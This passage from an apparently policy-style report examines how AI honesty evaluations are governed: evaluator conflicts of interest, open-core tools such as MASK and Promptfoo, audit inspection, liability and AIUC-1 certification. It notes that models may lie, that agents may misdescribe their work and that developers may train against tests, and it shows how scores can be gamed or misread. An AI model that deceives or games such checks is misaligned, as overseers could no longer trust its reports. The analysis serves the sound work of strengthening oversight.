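After Bak-Coleman posted about the forum's links to AI companies and their investors, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. He read it and wrote a second post about its loopholes. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict-of-interest policy that many medical journals share is about one page. He complains that AEF-1 ignores decades of research on conflicts of interest.

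His most persuasive objection concerns timing. The checklist asks whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or will join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- METR recorded "No" for simultaneous employment in its assessment of Anthropic, despite one evaluator's job talks with the company.
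- A researcher consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its published safety document for GPT-4o. The same researcher later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so readers did learn about them, although the question about employment would not have revealed them. AEF-1 also generally requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts, which a careful evaluator would take to include a job offer. But a checklist exists partly for less careful evaluators, and adding past work, consulting and job talks to the employment question would take almost no effort.

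Disclosure may not be enough when an evaluator is discussing a job with the developer. An evaluator who hopes to double a $300,000 salary stands to gain more each year than many of the consulting clients in the Indian ratings study paid in total. A better rule would remove the evaluator from the assessment while the talks continue. Transluce's policy doesn't clearly require this, because it commits only to excluding, at least, people who currently work for the developer or have a significant financial interest in it.

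AEF-1 has a similar gap for competitors. Its rule on control covers only the company whose system the evaluator is assessing, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. The evaluator would have to disclose that a competitor owns shares in it, but could still do the work. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which will assess OpenAI and has Anthropic as an investor. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the assessed company's competitors as well, which shows that the gap is easy to close in the wording of a rule.

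He also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about relatives and friends. In his deliberately silly example, an evaluator gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who then offers him a job there while he is assessing it. No specific question on the checklist would catch either conflict. The checklist would also miss the evaluator's fear that he won't be invited back if his report is harsh.

Bak-Coleman's complaint that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies is harder to fix. An evaluator can list its donors, but it often can't find out what they own. Under its policy, Transluce reports the share of its revenue that comes from AI companies' employees, whose interest in their employer is fairly obvious. It also promises to disclose with each evaluation whether the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees have funded Transluce. This partly answers the complaint, but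 it doesn't cover a foundation whose money came from AI shares. A large donor could disclose such holdings to the evaluator as a condition of the grant.

### The cost of strict separation

Many medical and scientific journals ask authors about interests from several years before submission, and *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. In December 2026, that period would reach back almost to the release of ChatGPT in late November 2022. If AEF-1 required evaluators to disclose interests from the same period, they would have some extra forms to fill in, but barring them from assessing any developer they had worked for in that time would exclude many of the people who best understand how that developer builds and tests its models today.

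Qualified evaluators are already scarce. Kalkar and colleagues report that they overlap heavily with the staff of frontier companies and the evaluators those companies hire. Many share friends, professional networks and opinions about which risks matter. Strict rules on sales and employment would not remove this familiarity, and they could leave even fewer people to do the work.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the design of a rule matters. If 60 people could carry out deep assessments, working in teams of six for four months at a time, as Apollo's team did at OpenAI, they could complete 30 a year. Four developers that each release a new version every 11 weeks would need about 19 a year.

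Suppose half of the 60 have recently worked for, advised or sold something to one of the four developers. If a rule barred them from all assessments, the remaining 30 people could complete only 15 a year, and some versions would not be assessed. If the rule barred each person only from assessing the developer they had ties to, and those ties were spread fairly evenly, all 60 could keep working and complete 30 assessments a year.

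This is a good argument for limiting most bans to assessments of a company's own clients while the field is small. A company that sells to OpenAI may still want OpenAI's rivals to look bad. But it usually has much less at stake in a verdict on a rival than in one on OpenAI, and other assessors can repeat the work if it looks unfair.

Sharing the work among organisations can also help. Brundage and colleagues recommend consortia and subcontracting where no single auditor has all the necessary expertise. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Kalkar and colleagues add that one lead organisation should remain accountable for the result. The lead could then be an organisation that sells nothing to the developer, while a specialist with some conflicts of interest does a limited part of the work.

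American panels that write heart treatment guidelines use a similar arrangement. Bak-Coleman notes that a member with a relevant tie to a drug company can join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations affected by that tie. The imagined vendor could likewise explain how its monitor works, hand over its records and point out where the model has misled it before. An assurer with no sales to the developer would choose the tests and decide the verdict.

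The vendor could still mislead that assurer by withholding records that show the monitor failing, which the assurer might not know to ask for. The assurer would need the right to collect its own evidence from the developer, and at least one person with enough technical skill to notice what was missing. If nobody without ties to the developer has that skill, the assurer should report that it can't reach a verdict, which Kalkar and colleagues think should be an acceptable result of any evaluation.

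## Open-source tools with paid services

An assurer can more easily find what a vendor left out when the vendor's software is public. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone run, change and share it. Some makers of AI evaluation tools release their basic software on these terms and sell extra features or services, a model known as open core. Outsiders can then check part of the vendor's work without its permission, but that may not include the most important part.

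### How free software makes money

A company that gives away a program can make money by selling a product or service that people want more once the program is popular. Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, compare this to giving away a razor to sell the blades. One of their examples is Red Hat, which sold support for the free operating system Linux and so gained potential customers as Linux spread. Giving the program away is profitable if the extra profit from the paid product or service is larger than the profit the company could have made by selling the program.

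AI evaluation companies have several kinds of blade to sell:

- Hosting: Langfuse, which makes open-source evaluation tools, earns money by running its software for customers, although they can run it themselves for free at any scale.
- Enterprise features: Promptfoo, which tests AI applications, charges large companies for shared dashboards, access controls and continuous monitoring, according to Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*.
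- Support: Promptfoo also assigns an engineer to customers who install its most expensive version on their own machines.
- Volume: Promptfoo's free users get 10,000 probes a month for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults, and paying customers can buy more. A probe is a single request to the system under test.
- Private tests: a company can publish its program and charge for the questions, or for running them.

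*Mixed Source* (Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes, 2009) models which parts of its software a company would open. The software has a base that works alone and extensions that are useless without it. Users improve whatever the company opens, but an open base also gives customers a free alternative to the paid product. A company with no rivals opens only the extensions if users would improve the software only a little and its services are worth little. With more help from users and more valuable services, it opens the base and sells the extensions, which is open core in the strict sense. When both are very valuable, it opens everything and earns money from services.

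In AI evaluation, the base is the harness (the program that puts questions to a model and records the answers), and the extensions are the tests. The UK AI Security Institute already offers a free harness, *Inspect*. The 2009 model predicts that a company facing a free base will be wary of opening its extensions, because anyone could combine the two into a complete free product. A vendor of honesty tests therefore has a commercial reason to keep its questions secret, in addition to the legitimate concern that developers could train on them. Outsiders can't tell which reason matters more to the vendor.

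The result is more complicated in the published version, *Mixed Source* (Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes, 2011), where how much of its software a company opens depends on the software's quality and on whether customers can combine it with the free alternative.

Openness is also weak evidence of quality. Lerner and Tirole expected companies to be most tempted to release their code when they were too small to compete or falling behind. In the 2009 model, the weaker of two competitors is also usually more eager to open its software. Some honesty tests may likewise be public because nobody would have paid for them.

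### What outsiders can check in one honesty test

MASK, the honesty benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is more open than most. In one public item, the model plays the press officer of a man who submitted fraudulent requests for absentee ballots, with instructions to protect his reputation by any means necessary. A member of the public then asks whether the reports are true and demands a yes or no. The table shows which parts of the evaluation an outsider can see when Scale AI publishes a model's score.

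| Part | Open or closed | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Open | Read the code, run it and look for errors |
| Prompts | 1,000 available on request | Judge whether the situations are fair tests of honesty |
| Grader | Method open, but the judges are OpenAI's models | Try another judge on the public items |
| Held-out items | 500 closed | Trust Scale AI |
| Model and settings | As much as the tester discloses | Repeat the test only if the tester gives enough detail |
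| Transcripts | Not on the leaderboard | Make new ones from the public items |
| Verdict | Scores and ranking rule open | Recalculate the ranking |

#### The harness and the grader

Rerunning the public part of MASK takes little time and compute. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, includes a version that makes about nine calls to language models for each item. According to its documentation, running all 1,000 items took about 50 minutes with a small Claude model as both subject and judge.

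The same documentation lists errors that the maintainers have fixed, including two scoring errors they fixed in the spring of 2026. In one, the program calculated accuracy using a total that included items on which the tester never asks the model what it believes, which made models look less accurate than they were. On 274 of the 1,000 public items, the prompt supplies the facts. If the program had wrongly included all of those in the total, a model that was right on 60% of the rest would have appeared to be about 44% accurate.

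The program's other error was to treat a vague answer to a follow-up question as a contradiction and conclude that the model had no belief. MASK counts a lie only when the model has a belief, so this error would tend to make models look more honest. In mid-2025, the Inspect version gave GPT-4o an honesty score of 62.9% and GPT-4.1 a score of 57.9%, while Scale AI's leaderboard had them at 60.07% and 51.13%. The error may explain some of the gap. But the Inspect scores come from 300 public items and Scale AI's from its private ones, and chance could just about explain a difference of that size.

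Outsiders could find these errors because the code was public, and they could have done so sooner, since the Inspect version dates from at least July 2025. Publishing code helps only if someone reads it carefully, and few people do. Lerner and Tirole cite a survey of 3,149 open-source projects in which the most active tenth of contributors wrote 72% of the code and more than three quarters contributed only once.

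The grader is only partly open. Scale Labs uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to interpret yes-or-no answers and OpenAI's o3-mini to interpret numerical ones, and then ranks OpenAI's models against their rivals. Nothing suggests that the grading is biased towards OpenAI's models. Anyone can check this on the public items by grading them with another company's model and seeing whether the scores change, but only Scale AI can do so on the private items.

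Openness about how the questions were written also helps. Scale AI discloses that its writers looked for prompts that would trip up seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A model from another company might have an advantage, because the writers weren't looking for its weaknesses. However, Grok 2, which was not on the list, lied more often than any of the other nine models that Ren and colleagues compared.

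#### What the tester ran and what it left out

A score is hard to interpret unless readers know exactly what the tester ran. Ren and colleagues found that adding a short instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of one small Llama model by about 12 points. A tester who added such an instruction without disclosing it could mislead readers even after publishing every question and all of its code.

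Testers often leave out details that readers need. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. Where developers and outsiders had reported the same tests, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details and developers supplied none.

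Repeat tests are also rare. In the same collection, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Different settings could explain many of these disagreements, but readers can't check that if nobody reports the settings.

Even full details of one run don't show how many other runs the tester discarded. Suppose a model lies on 10% of items, and a developer tests it on five different samples of 100 items. By chance alone, the best of the five results would typically show a lie rate of about 6.5%. The developer could publish that result with its questions, code and transcripts. An outsider who repeated the run would probably get a similar result, because that sample happened to contain questions on which the model lies less often.

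A developer can also choose which benchmarks to report. It might run six honesty tests and publish only the two on which its model did well. Open code makes it easy to confirm those two scores but doesn't reveal that the developer ran the other four tests.

### Secret questions and independent reruns

Keeping some questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from checking the score. As a compromise, a second party trusted by both the developer and the vendor could rerun the secret questions and confirm the score.

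MASK has most of this arrangement, but Scale AI's private items can reveal only substantial memorisation of the public ones. A model that lied on 10% of the 1,000 public items would have to lie on more than about 13% of the 500 private ones before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference. Scale AI also helped write the test, so its leaderboard isn't an independent check. A university or public body could provide one if it held a copy of the private items.

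Testing can also expose secret questions. Most leading models run only on their developers' computers, so a tester has to send the questions there. The developer could keep them unless a contract forbids it, and the tester would struggle to prove that it had. A cautious assurer would therefore use each question only once with each developer. If a developer released a new version every 11 weeks and each assessment took 500 fresh questions, the assurer would need nearly 2,400 a year. Scale AI kept about 65% of the prompts it collected for MASK, and at that rate writers would have to draft more than 3,600 to produce enough.

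That would be expensive, which is a fair reason to charge for private tests. Hosting the test also has an advantage over releasing it openly, because a developer with its own copy can practise in private as often as it likes. When Transluce announced in 2024 that it would build open tools for examining AI models, a reader of the announcement objected that people game any measure they are given, and pointed out that a company running the test as a service knows how many attempts a developer has made.

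Besides recalculating the score, the second party should therefore run the model that ordinary customers get, record the number of attempts, and read at least some of the transcripts. Its findings would still depend on the vendor's choice of questions, because a test that is too easy gives the same flattering result whoever runs it.

### When the licence changes

People who rely on an open tool may also worry about whether it will stay open. Lerner and Tirole warned that a company may be unable to credibly promise to keep its code public. In 1998, Netscape released part of its web browser's code, but the licence it first proposed would have let it use outsiders' contributions in a private product. Programmers were suspicious, and the project received only about two dozen postings from outside developers in its first year, though the code was also badly organised for sharing. Netscape eventually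 adopted a stricter licence that removed this right.

Several successful open-source companies have since changed their licences, mainly because cloud providers such as Amazon were selling hosted versions of their software. Hosting was how the companies themselves hoped to make money.

| Company | Year | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | 2018 | Required anyone selling the database as a service to publish the code for the whole service | Amazon launched its own compatible database |
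| Elastic | 2021 | Replaced a permissive licence with restricted ones | Amazon started a fork, OpenSearch; Elastic added an open-source option in 2024 |
| HashiCorp | 2023 | Barred competitors from using new versions in rival products | Other companies started OpenTofu, a fork of its Terraform software; IBM later bought HashiCorp |
| Redis | 2024 | Replaced a permissive licence with restricted ones | Amazon, Google and others backed a fork, Valkey; Redis added an open-source option in 2025 |

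A fork is a separate version that other people develop from the same code. Forks are possible because a company can change the licence for future versions but can't take back the versions it has already released. People could therefore still check an assurance report based on an open harness after a licence change, as long as somebody had kept a copy of the harness and the questions.

Forks can be hard to sustain. Lerner and Tirole point out that splitting a project leaves each version with fewer contributors, and that the people who leave may have no obvious leader. OpenSearch and Valkey had the backing of some of the world's richest companies, which needed the software for their own businesses. If a vendor closed an honesty tool, AI developers would probably have the most money and motivation to maintain a fork. They could keep the code working, but a hospital would have no reason to trust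 their version more than the vendor's.

A fork also lacks anything that was never in the public code, such as secret questions, hosted graders, and staff who know how models have evaded the test before. More importantly, it can't restore the vendor's independence. If a developer buys the vendor, outsiders can copy the software immediately, but they still need to find another organisation whose verdict they can trust.

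### Inspect, Docent and Promptfoo

Three widely used evaluation tools have different owners. Inspect belongs to the British government's AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell alongside it. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the code. METR has built its own open-source platform on top of Inspect, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Generality Labs, a separate London nonprofit, maintains the collection of ready-made tests for Inspect. According to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, only pre-approved contributors can now propose changes to the code, though anyone can report a faulty test and upload records that demonstrate the problem.

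Public funding removes the need to hold back features for paying customers. If several rival evaluators use the same harness, they are more likely to notice its faults, though they could also all miss the same one. Using Inspect doesn't make an evaluation independent, since a developer can use it to test its own models.

Transluce makes Docent, the tool for searching the records that AI agents produce. In an appeal for donations, Transluce describes its tools as open source and reports that more than 25 organisations have used Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and Apollo. Anthropic used it in its safety analysis of Claude 4 before release. Earned income provided about 20% of Transluce's funding at the time, and Transluce hoped to turn that income into a sustainable business. It wanted donations partly so that it could put the public interest first when commercial incentives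 conflicted with it.

Most people who use Docent upload their records to Transluce's website. Transluce's *Self-hosting* describes running the software on one's own machines as "not a generally supported path today", though the team will help enterprise buyers and others with sensitive data. This is a reasonable use of a small organisation's engineers, but an evaluator whose contract forbids it to share a developer's records may need Transluce's help to use the tool, even if the licence allows it to run the software itself.

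#### Promptfoo's sale to OpenAI

Promptfoo shows how quickly a tool's owner can change. In March 2026, less than two years after the first funding for their company, which was built around open-source testing, its founders announced that they had agreed to sell it to OpenAI. In the announcement, *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo said that more than 350,000 developers had used Promptfoo, as had teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest American companies. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) reports that investors had valued Promptfoo at $119 million the year before. OpenAI did not disclose what it paid.

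Before its sale, Promptfoo would have had a lot to lose from a dishonest verdict because it had so many outside customers, like the firm in the earlier example that sold to hospitals and banks. Those customers provided much weaker protection after the sale, because Promptfoo's new owner earns far more from selling models than it could lose if people stopped buying a testing tool.

OpenAI has kept its promise about the code so far. OpenAI (2026) said it would continue building the open-source project while adding Promptfoo's technology to Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. According to Promptfoo's code page, the software is now part of OpenAI and still has an MIT licence. The page also still advertises side-by-side comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Anyone can inspect how the program makes those comparisons, an advantage over a closed tool with the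 same owner.

But Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* explains that certain red-team tests, including those for harmful content and bias, need Promptfoo's servers to generate or grade them. If users have not set up another grader, the program also sends those servers the prompt and the tested system's response. A company testing a rival's model could therefore be sending the results to a business OpenAI owns. Customers who pay for the on-premise version can run everything on their own machines and send nothing out. A fork of the public code would not include the services on Promptfoo's servers.

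OpenAI's *Red teaming* directs people to Promptfoo for open-source testing and sells enterprises a managed service with more help for coordination and reporting. The service's terms forbid using it to analyse third-party code without OpenAI's written permission. This rule can prevent people from attacking software they don't own, but it also means that an independent assurer couldn't freely use the service to examine another company's product. The assurer could still use the open-source program.

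Promptfoo mainly tests applications for security problems, so its sale to OpenAI doesn't show that OpenAI controls a leading honesty test. But a vendor of honesty tools could be sold in the same way, and the tools' open licence wouldn't give relying parties a say in the sale.

### Better tests for paying customers

Open core makes some kinds of cheating much riskier. In the earlier example, with a 5% chance of exposure, lying was unprofitable only if exposure would cost the vendor more than $50 million. If public code and questions raised that chance to 50%, the threshold would fall to $5 million. A vendor that rigged the scoring would face this higher risk, because outsiders could rerun it. A vendor that picked the best of five runs, or agreed to leave out an embarrassing transcript, might still face only a 5% chance of exposure, so a dishonest vendor would cheat in the part that outsiders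 can't see.

Open core also gives an honest vendor a reason to let its free test fall behind, because customers won't pay for private tests that find no more than the free one. Lerner and Tirole worried that programmers would stop contributing to open projects when they had an idea that might make them rich, and a researcher who invents a much better way to catch a lying model could easily be in that position.

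Suppose a model lies on 4% of items in a vendor's free test and 11% in its new private test. The developer pays for the private test, uses it to improve the next model, and publishes the 4%. That figure is accurate, and outsiders can reproduce it by rerunning the free test, but a hospital that relied on it would underestimate how often the model lies. The vendor needn't have lied to anyone, but it has sold the more informative result to the developer, which benefits from keeping it quiet.

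The developer may also train against the private test, so the vendor would need a third test for its verdicts and would again have to decide whether to sell it.

Some simple commitments would help. A vendor could promise to use its best available test for any public verdict and to disclose when a paying customer has had access to a better one. It could also publish each set of private questions, with the transcripts, once it has replaced the questions. If developers keep releasing new versions every few months, most secret questions could become public within a year or so. Outsiders could then check old verdicts, and a vendor that had gone easy on a client would risk being found out.

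## Accreditation, re-testing, liability and insurance

Publishing old test questions would let outsiders check an assurer's past verdicts, but nobody would be required to check them. In older industries, accreditation bodies are responsible for inspecting certifiers, and a regulator is responsible for inspecting the auditors of listed companies. Courts and insurers deal with some of the mistakes these inspectors miss.

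### Who checks the certifiers

UKAS accredits certifiers in Britain, RvA does so in the Netherlands, and ANAB is the best-known American body that does this work. These bodies review one another under international agreements, and no higher body reviews them.

Accreditation for AI is new. ANAB granted its first accreditation for certifying companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that was accredited the following May. A year later UKAS was still running a pilot. BSI, a large British certifier, now lists accreditation from three bodies, including ANAB and UKAS.

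An accreditation lasts at most five years under the ISO rules, and the accreditation body must reassess the certifier at least every two years. UKAS visits every year. Its assessors read a sample of files, check the staff's qualifications, ask how the certifier handles complaints and conflicts of interest, and watch the certifier's auditors work at a client's offices. For AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements on auditors' technical knowledge of AI and covers the certifier's liability and financing, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*.

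Losing accreditation can end a whole line of a certifier's business, because its clients then have at most six months to move their certificates to another accredited firm. Certifiers pay the bodies that accredit them, which appears to repeat the conflict of interest between certifiers and their own clients. European law reduces this problem by allowing only one accreditation body per country, so a certifier there can't easily shop for a lenient one.

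The threat of losing accreditation works only where customers insist on it. If no law or contract requires accreditation, a certifier that loses it can keep selling certificates, and a vendor of honesty tools that never applied has no accreditation to lose. Accreditation assessors also mostly check whether the certifier follows its own procedures, so they could confirm that an honesty assurer used qualified staff and kept good records without learning whether the model lies.

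### Inspecting finished audits

American audit regulation goes further by re-examining finished audits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted what auditors may sell to their clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Until then, accounting firms had mostly reviewed each other.

The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random. They read the working papers, question the audit team and decide whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for the inspections, so the auditors can't threaten to take their business elsewhere.

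Inspectors found that the auditor lacked enough evidence in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024, even though the firms knew they might be inspected. These findings don't mean the accounts were wrong, and the figures overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors choose audits they think are more likely to have problems.

Inspections seem to improve audits. The best evidence comes from foreign firms that audit companies listed in America, because some governments refused to let the PCAOB's inspectors in. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared firms the PCAOB could inspect with firms it could not. The firms it could inspect gave more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of adjusting profits. Within America, *Public Oversight and Reporting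 Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to surprises in reported profits after inspections began, as one would expect if investors trusted the figures more.

Neither study can separate the effect of inspectors reading auditors' files from the effect of auditors fearing punishment, and countries that barred inspectors may differ in other ways. But the PCAOB both inspects and punishes, and an AI regulator could too.

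The system has two weaknesses that an AI version could avoid. Public inspection reports don't name the clients, so investors can't tell which audits were poor, and criticism of a firm's quality controls stays secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year. Inspections also depend on surprise. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB, obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB's inspectors planned to review, and reworked the papers for some of them. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

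### Why honesty verdicts need re-testing

PCAOB inspectors can learn a lot from an audit file because auditing standards describe sufficient evidence. There is no agreed equivalent for AI honesty. The UK government warns that certifying assurance methods now could imply a consensus that doesn't exist, and cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. An inspector could therefore find an assurer's file excellent even though the assurer had used a bad metric.

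The scoring errors in the Inspect version of MASK show that a tester can run the approved program and still report a wrong score. The file on an affected test would have contained the right questions, the model's real answers and a wrong score. An inspector who checked only that the tester had run the approved program would have missed the error.

Re-testing checks the verdict itself. Suppose an assurer reports that an agent misdescribes its work in 2% of tasks, when the true figure is 6%. A second assurer runs 200 fresh tasks and treats nine or more false reports from the agent as a warning. If it recognises false reports reliably, it will catch the understatement about 85% of the time. If the 2% figure were correct, it would wrongly raise a warning only about 2% of the time.

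If a public body ordered this re-test for a random fifth of all verdicts, an assurer that lied would face a 17% chance of exposure through re-testing as well as the original 5%, or about 21% in total. In the earlier example, the loss needed to make honesty more profitable than lying would fall from $50 million to about $12 million, even with the vendor still selling the developer $4 million of products. Four leading developers would need roughly nineteen assessments a year, which would mean about four re-tests.

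The second assurer would need more than a copy of the report:

- The same model in the same configuration, including the system prompt and the tools the agent could use. Developers would have to keep retired versions in working order, because a re-test will often start after the next release.
- The original test items, plus new ones of its own.
- The first assurer's transcripts, its detector's error rates and the number of attempts the developer made.
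- Secrecy about which verdicts it will repeat, for the reason KPMG demonstrated.
- A right to publish its result that neither the developer nor the first assurer can veto.

A second assurer should run the original items first, then new ones. If it can't reproduce the first result, somebody made a mistake, misreported the score or tested a different model. If the original items give the same score and the new ones give a much worse one, the first assurer may have been honest but used a test that was too narrow or that the developer had trained the model to pass. Without this step, two honest assurers who chose different scenarios could spend months disputing each other's competence.

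Access is the hardest item on the list. The UK government reports that assurers often struggle to get the information they need, partly because developers fear exposing commercial secrets and partly because some never stored the information in a usable form. A possible solution is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where an assessor can run tests without taking the model or data away. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have piloted one. An enclave could suit a second assurer well, since the developer would only have to set it up once.

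### When a hospital can sue

A developer that receives a careless report can sue its assurer for breach of contract. A hospital that relied on the same report has no contract with the assurer, so its chances of winning depend on where it sues.

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court considered a lender that had relied on an auditor's certificate. Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to expose auditors who were merely careless to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class," though they could still be liable for fraud. Many states now take a middle position, under which someone who supplies information owes a duty of care to a limited group they know will receive it. A hospital might qualify if the assurer knew it was waiting for the report, but probably wouldn't if it found the report on a website. English law is similarly cautious.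 In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to an investor who used the accounts to decide on a takeover.

Certification marks may be different, because their purpose is to persuade strangers. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a shopper sue the publisher of Good Housekeeping magazine after she slipped in shoes that carried its seal. The publisher hadn't made or sold the shoes, but it had encouraged people to buy them by claiming to have examined them. That reasoning would fit an "honest AI" badge quite well, at least where someone was physically injured. Courts tend to be less willing to allow claims for purely financial losses.

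A hospital that overcomes this obstacle must still prove that the assurer was careless. A missed lie is not enough to prove this, because a detector that catches 80% of lies will miss some even when used carefully. The hospital must also show that it relied on the report and that the deception caused its loss, which would be difficult if the evidence is on the developer's machines. Even patients with PIP implants, whose defect was easy to demonstrate, spent years in court.

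Assurers can reduce their exposure further with a disclaimer, typically a statement that the report is only for the client. Disclaimers often work. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), a bank that gave a careless reference for a customer avoided liability because it had given the reference "without responsibility". English law now requires many such disclaimers to be reasonable. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on one against the buyer of a modest house, who could hardly have been expected to commission a second survey. A court might be less willing to protect a hospital that has lawyers and a technology department.

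Readers should check for a disclaimer before looking at the score, because an assurer that advertises a verdict but tells the public not to rely on it has not promised outsiders anything.

#### Why not make assurers pay for everything?

Unlimited liability could raise L, the loss from exposure, but also make assessments unprofitable for honest, careful assurers. In an invented example, 500 hospitals each lose $1 million because of a mistaken report, so the claims total $500 million. An assurer with a 1% chance of making such a mistake would expect to lose $5 million on an assessment that earns it $1 million. It would have to charge at least six times as much or find other work.

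The firms that stayed might be the ones that liability deters least. A company with $5 million in assets can't pay $500 million, so liability beyond $5 million does little to deter it. A large accounting firm with a lot to lose would be the first to leave.

Credit rating agencies pulled back in 2010 when their legal exposure grew. The Dodd-Frank Act, America's main response to the financial crisis, removed an exemption that had protected them from liability when a bond's official offering documents quoted their ratings. The big agencies then refused to let issuers quote them. Rules for public offerings of asset-backed bonds required the documents to include ratings, so new offerings stalled. Within days the SEC told issuers that it would not enforce the requirement. AI honesty assurance has only a few young firms, compared with three dominant agencies in a rating market that had existed for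 decades, so losing two or three could leave nobody to do the work.

A cap on liability for honest mistakes, with no cap for fraud, seems better. Germany caps the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million for ordinary negligence. With a $20 million cap, the careful assurer in the example would expect to lose $200,000 per assessment, which it could insure against and include in its price. The law would have to require that insurance, because a small firm might otherwise be unable to pay the $20 million. Insurers generally won't cover deliberate fraud, so a dishonest owner would still risk everything the firm had.

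### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has built its business on the idea that insurance can make certificates trustworthy. According to Fortune (2025), it launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

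The division of labour is unusual.

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writes and updates the standard | AIUC, with advice from companies and security executives |
| Approves the auditors | AIUC |
| Helps the client fix gaps before the tests | AIUC |
| Tests the agent, at first and then every quarter | AIUC |
| Audits policies and controls | Schellman, BSI or another approved firm |
| Issues the certificate | AIUC |
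| Designs and prices the insurance | AIUC |
| Pays the claims | A licensed insurer |

The process takes most clients four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC looks for gaps, helps the client close them, including by updating policies and technical safeguards, and then runs its tests. The outside audit comes last. Schellman, the first firm AIUC approved, stresses that it acts only as an assessor and doesn't sell the client advice. That is a good rule, but AIUC still tests safeguards it helped put in place, which is plainly self-review.

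The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser raises further problems in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the client decides what to submit and which tools and data the assessment covers. The client also picks its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business, as they do for SOC 2 reports. AIUC accredits those auditors itself, whereas an outside body accredits certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. Zeltser still considers the certificate useful evidence that somebody tested agent-specific controls, which older certificates don't provide.

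#### What the tests cover

AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of scenarios based on real incidents, such as attempts to trick it into leaking data or misusing a tool. The voice company ElevenLabs, AIUC's first insured client, reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. That is a respectable amount of testing, but it averages only about 417 tests per category. If an agent passed all 417, its true failure rate on that kind of test could still be as high as 0.7%, or 7,000 failures in a million calls.

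Honesty is not one of AIUC-1's six areas. Its hallucination tests check for false statements, whether or not the model believes them, so in this respect AIUC-1 is closer to a test of accuracy. A hospital that wanted to know whether an agent would hide a mistake would need to ask which test scenarios, if any, gave the agent a reason to hide one.

The quarterly retests are AIUC-1's best feature, because an agent often changes too much within a year for an annual audit to still describe it. However, the certificate lasts 12 months and reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results as well. In *AIUC-1 Explained*, Mindgard, which sells security testing, found no published procedure for what happens after a failed retest. AIUC should publish one, because buyers can't otherwise know how long an agent may keep its certificate after failing.

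A retest by AIUC can reveal that an agent has got worse, but it isn't an independent check on the first test. If AIUC's scenarios or graders miss a kind of failure, the next quarter's test will probably miss it too.

#### The accountants join in

In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body that oversees SOC 2, partnered with AIUC (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). Their joint offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and includes the quarterly retests.

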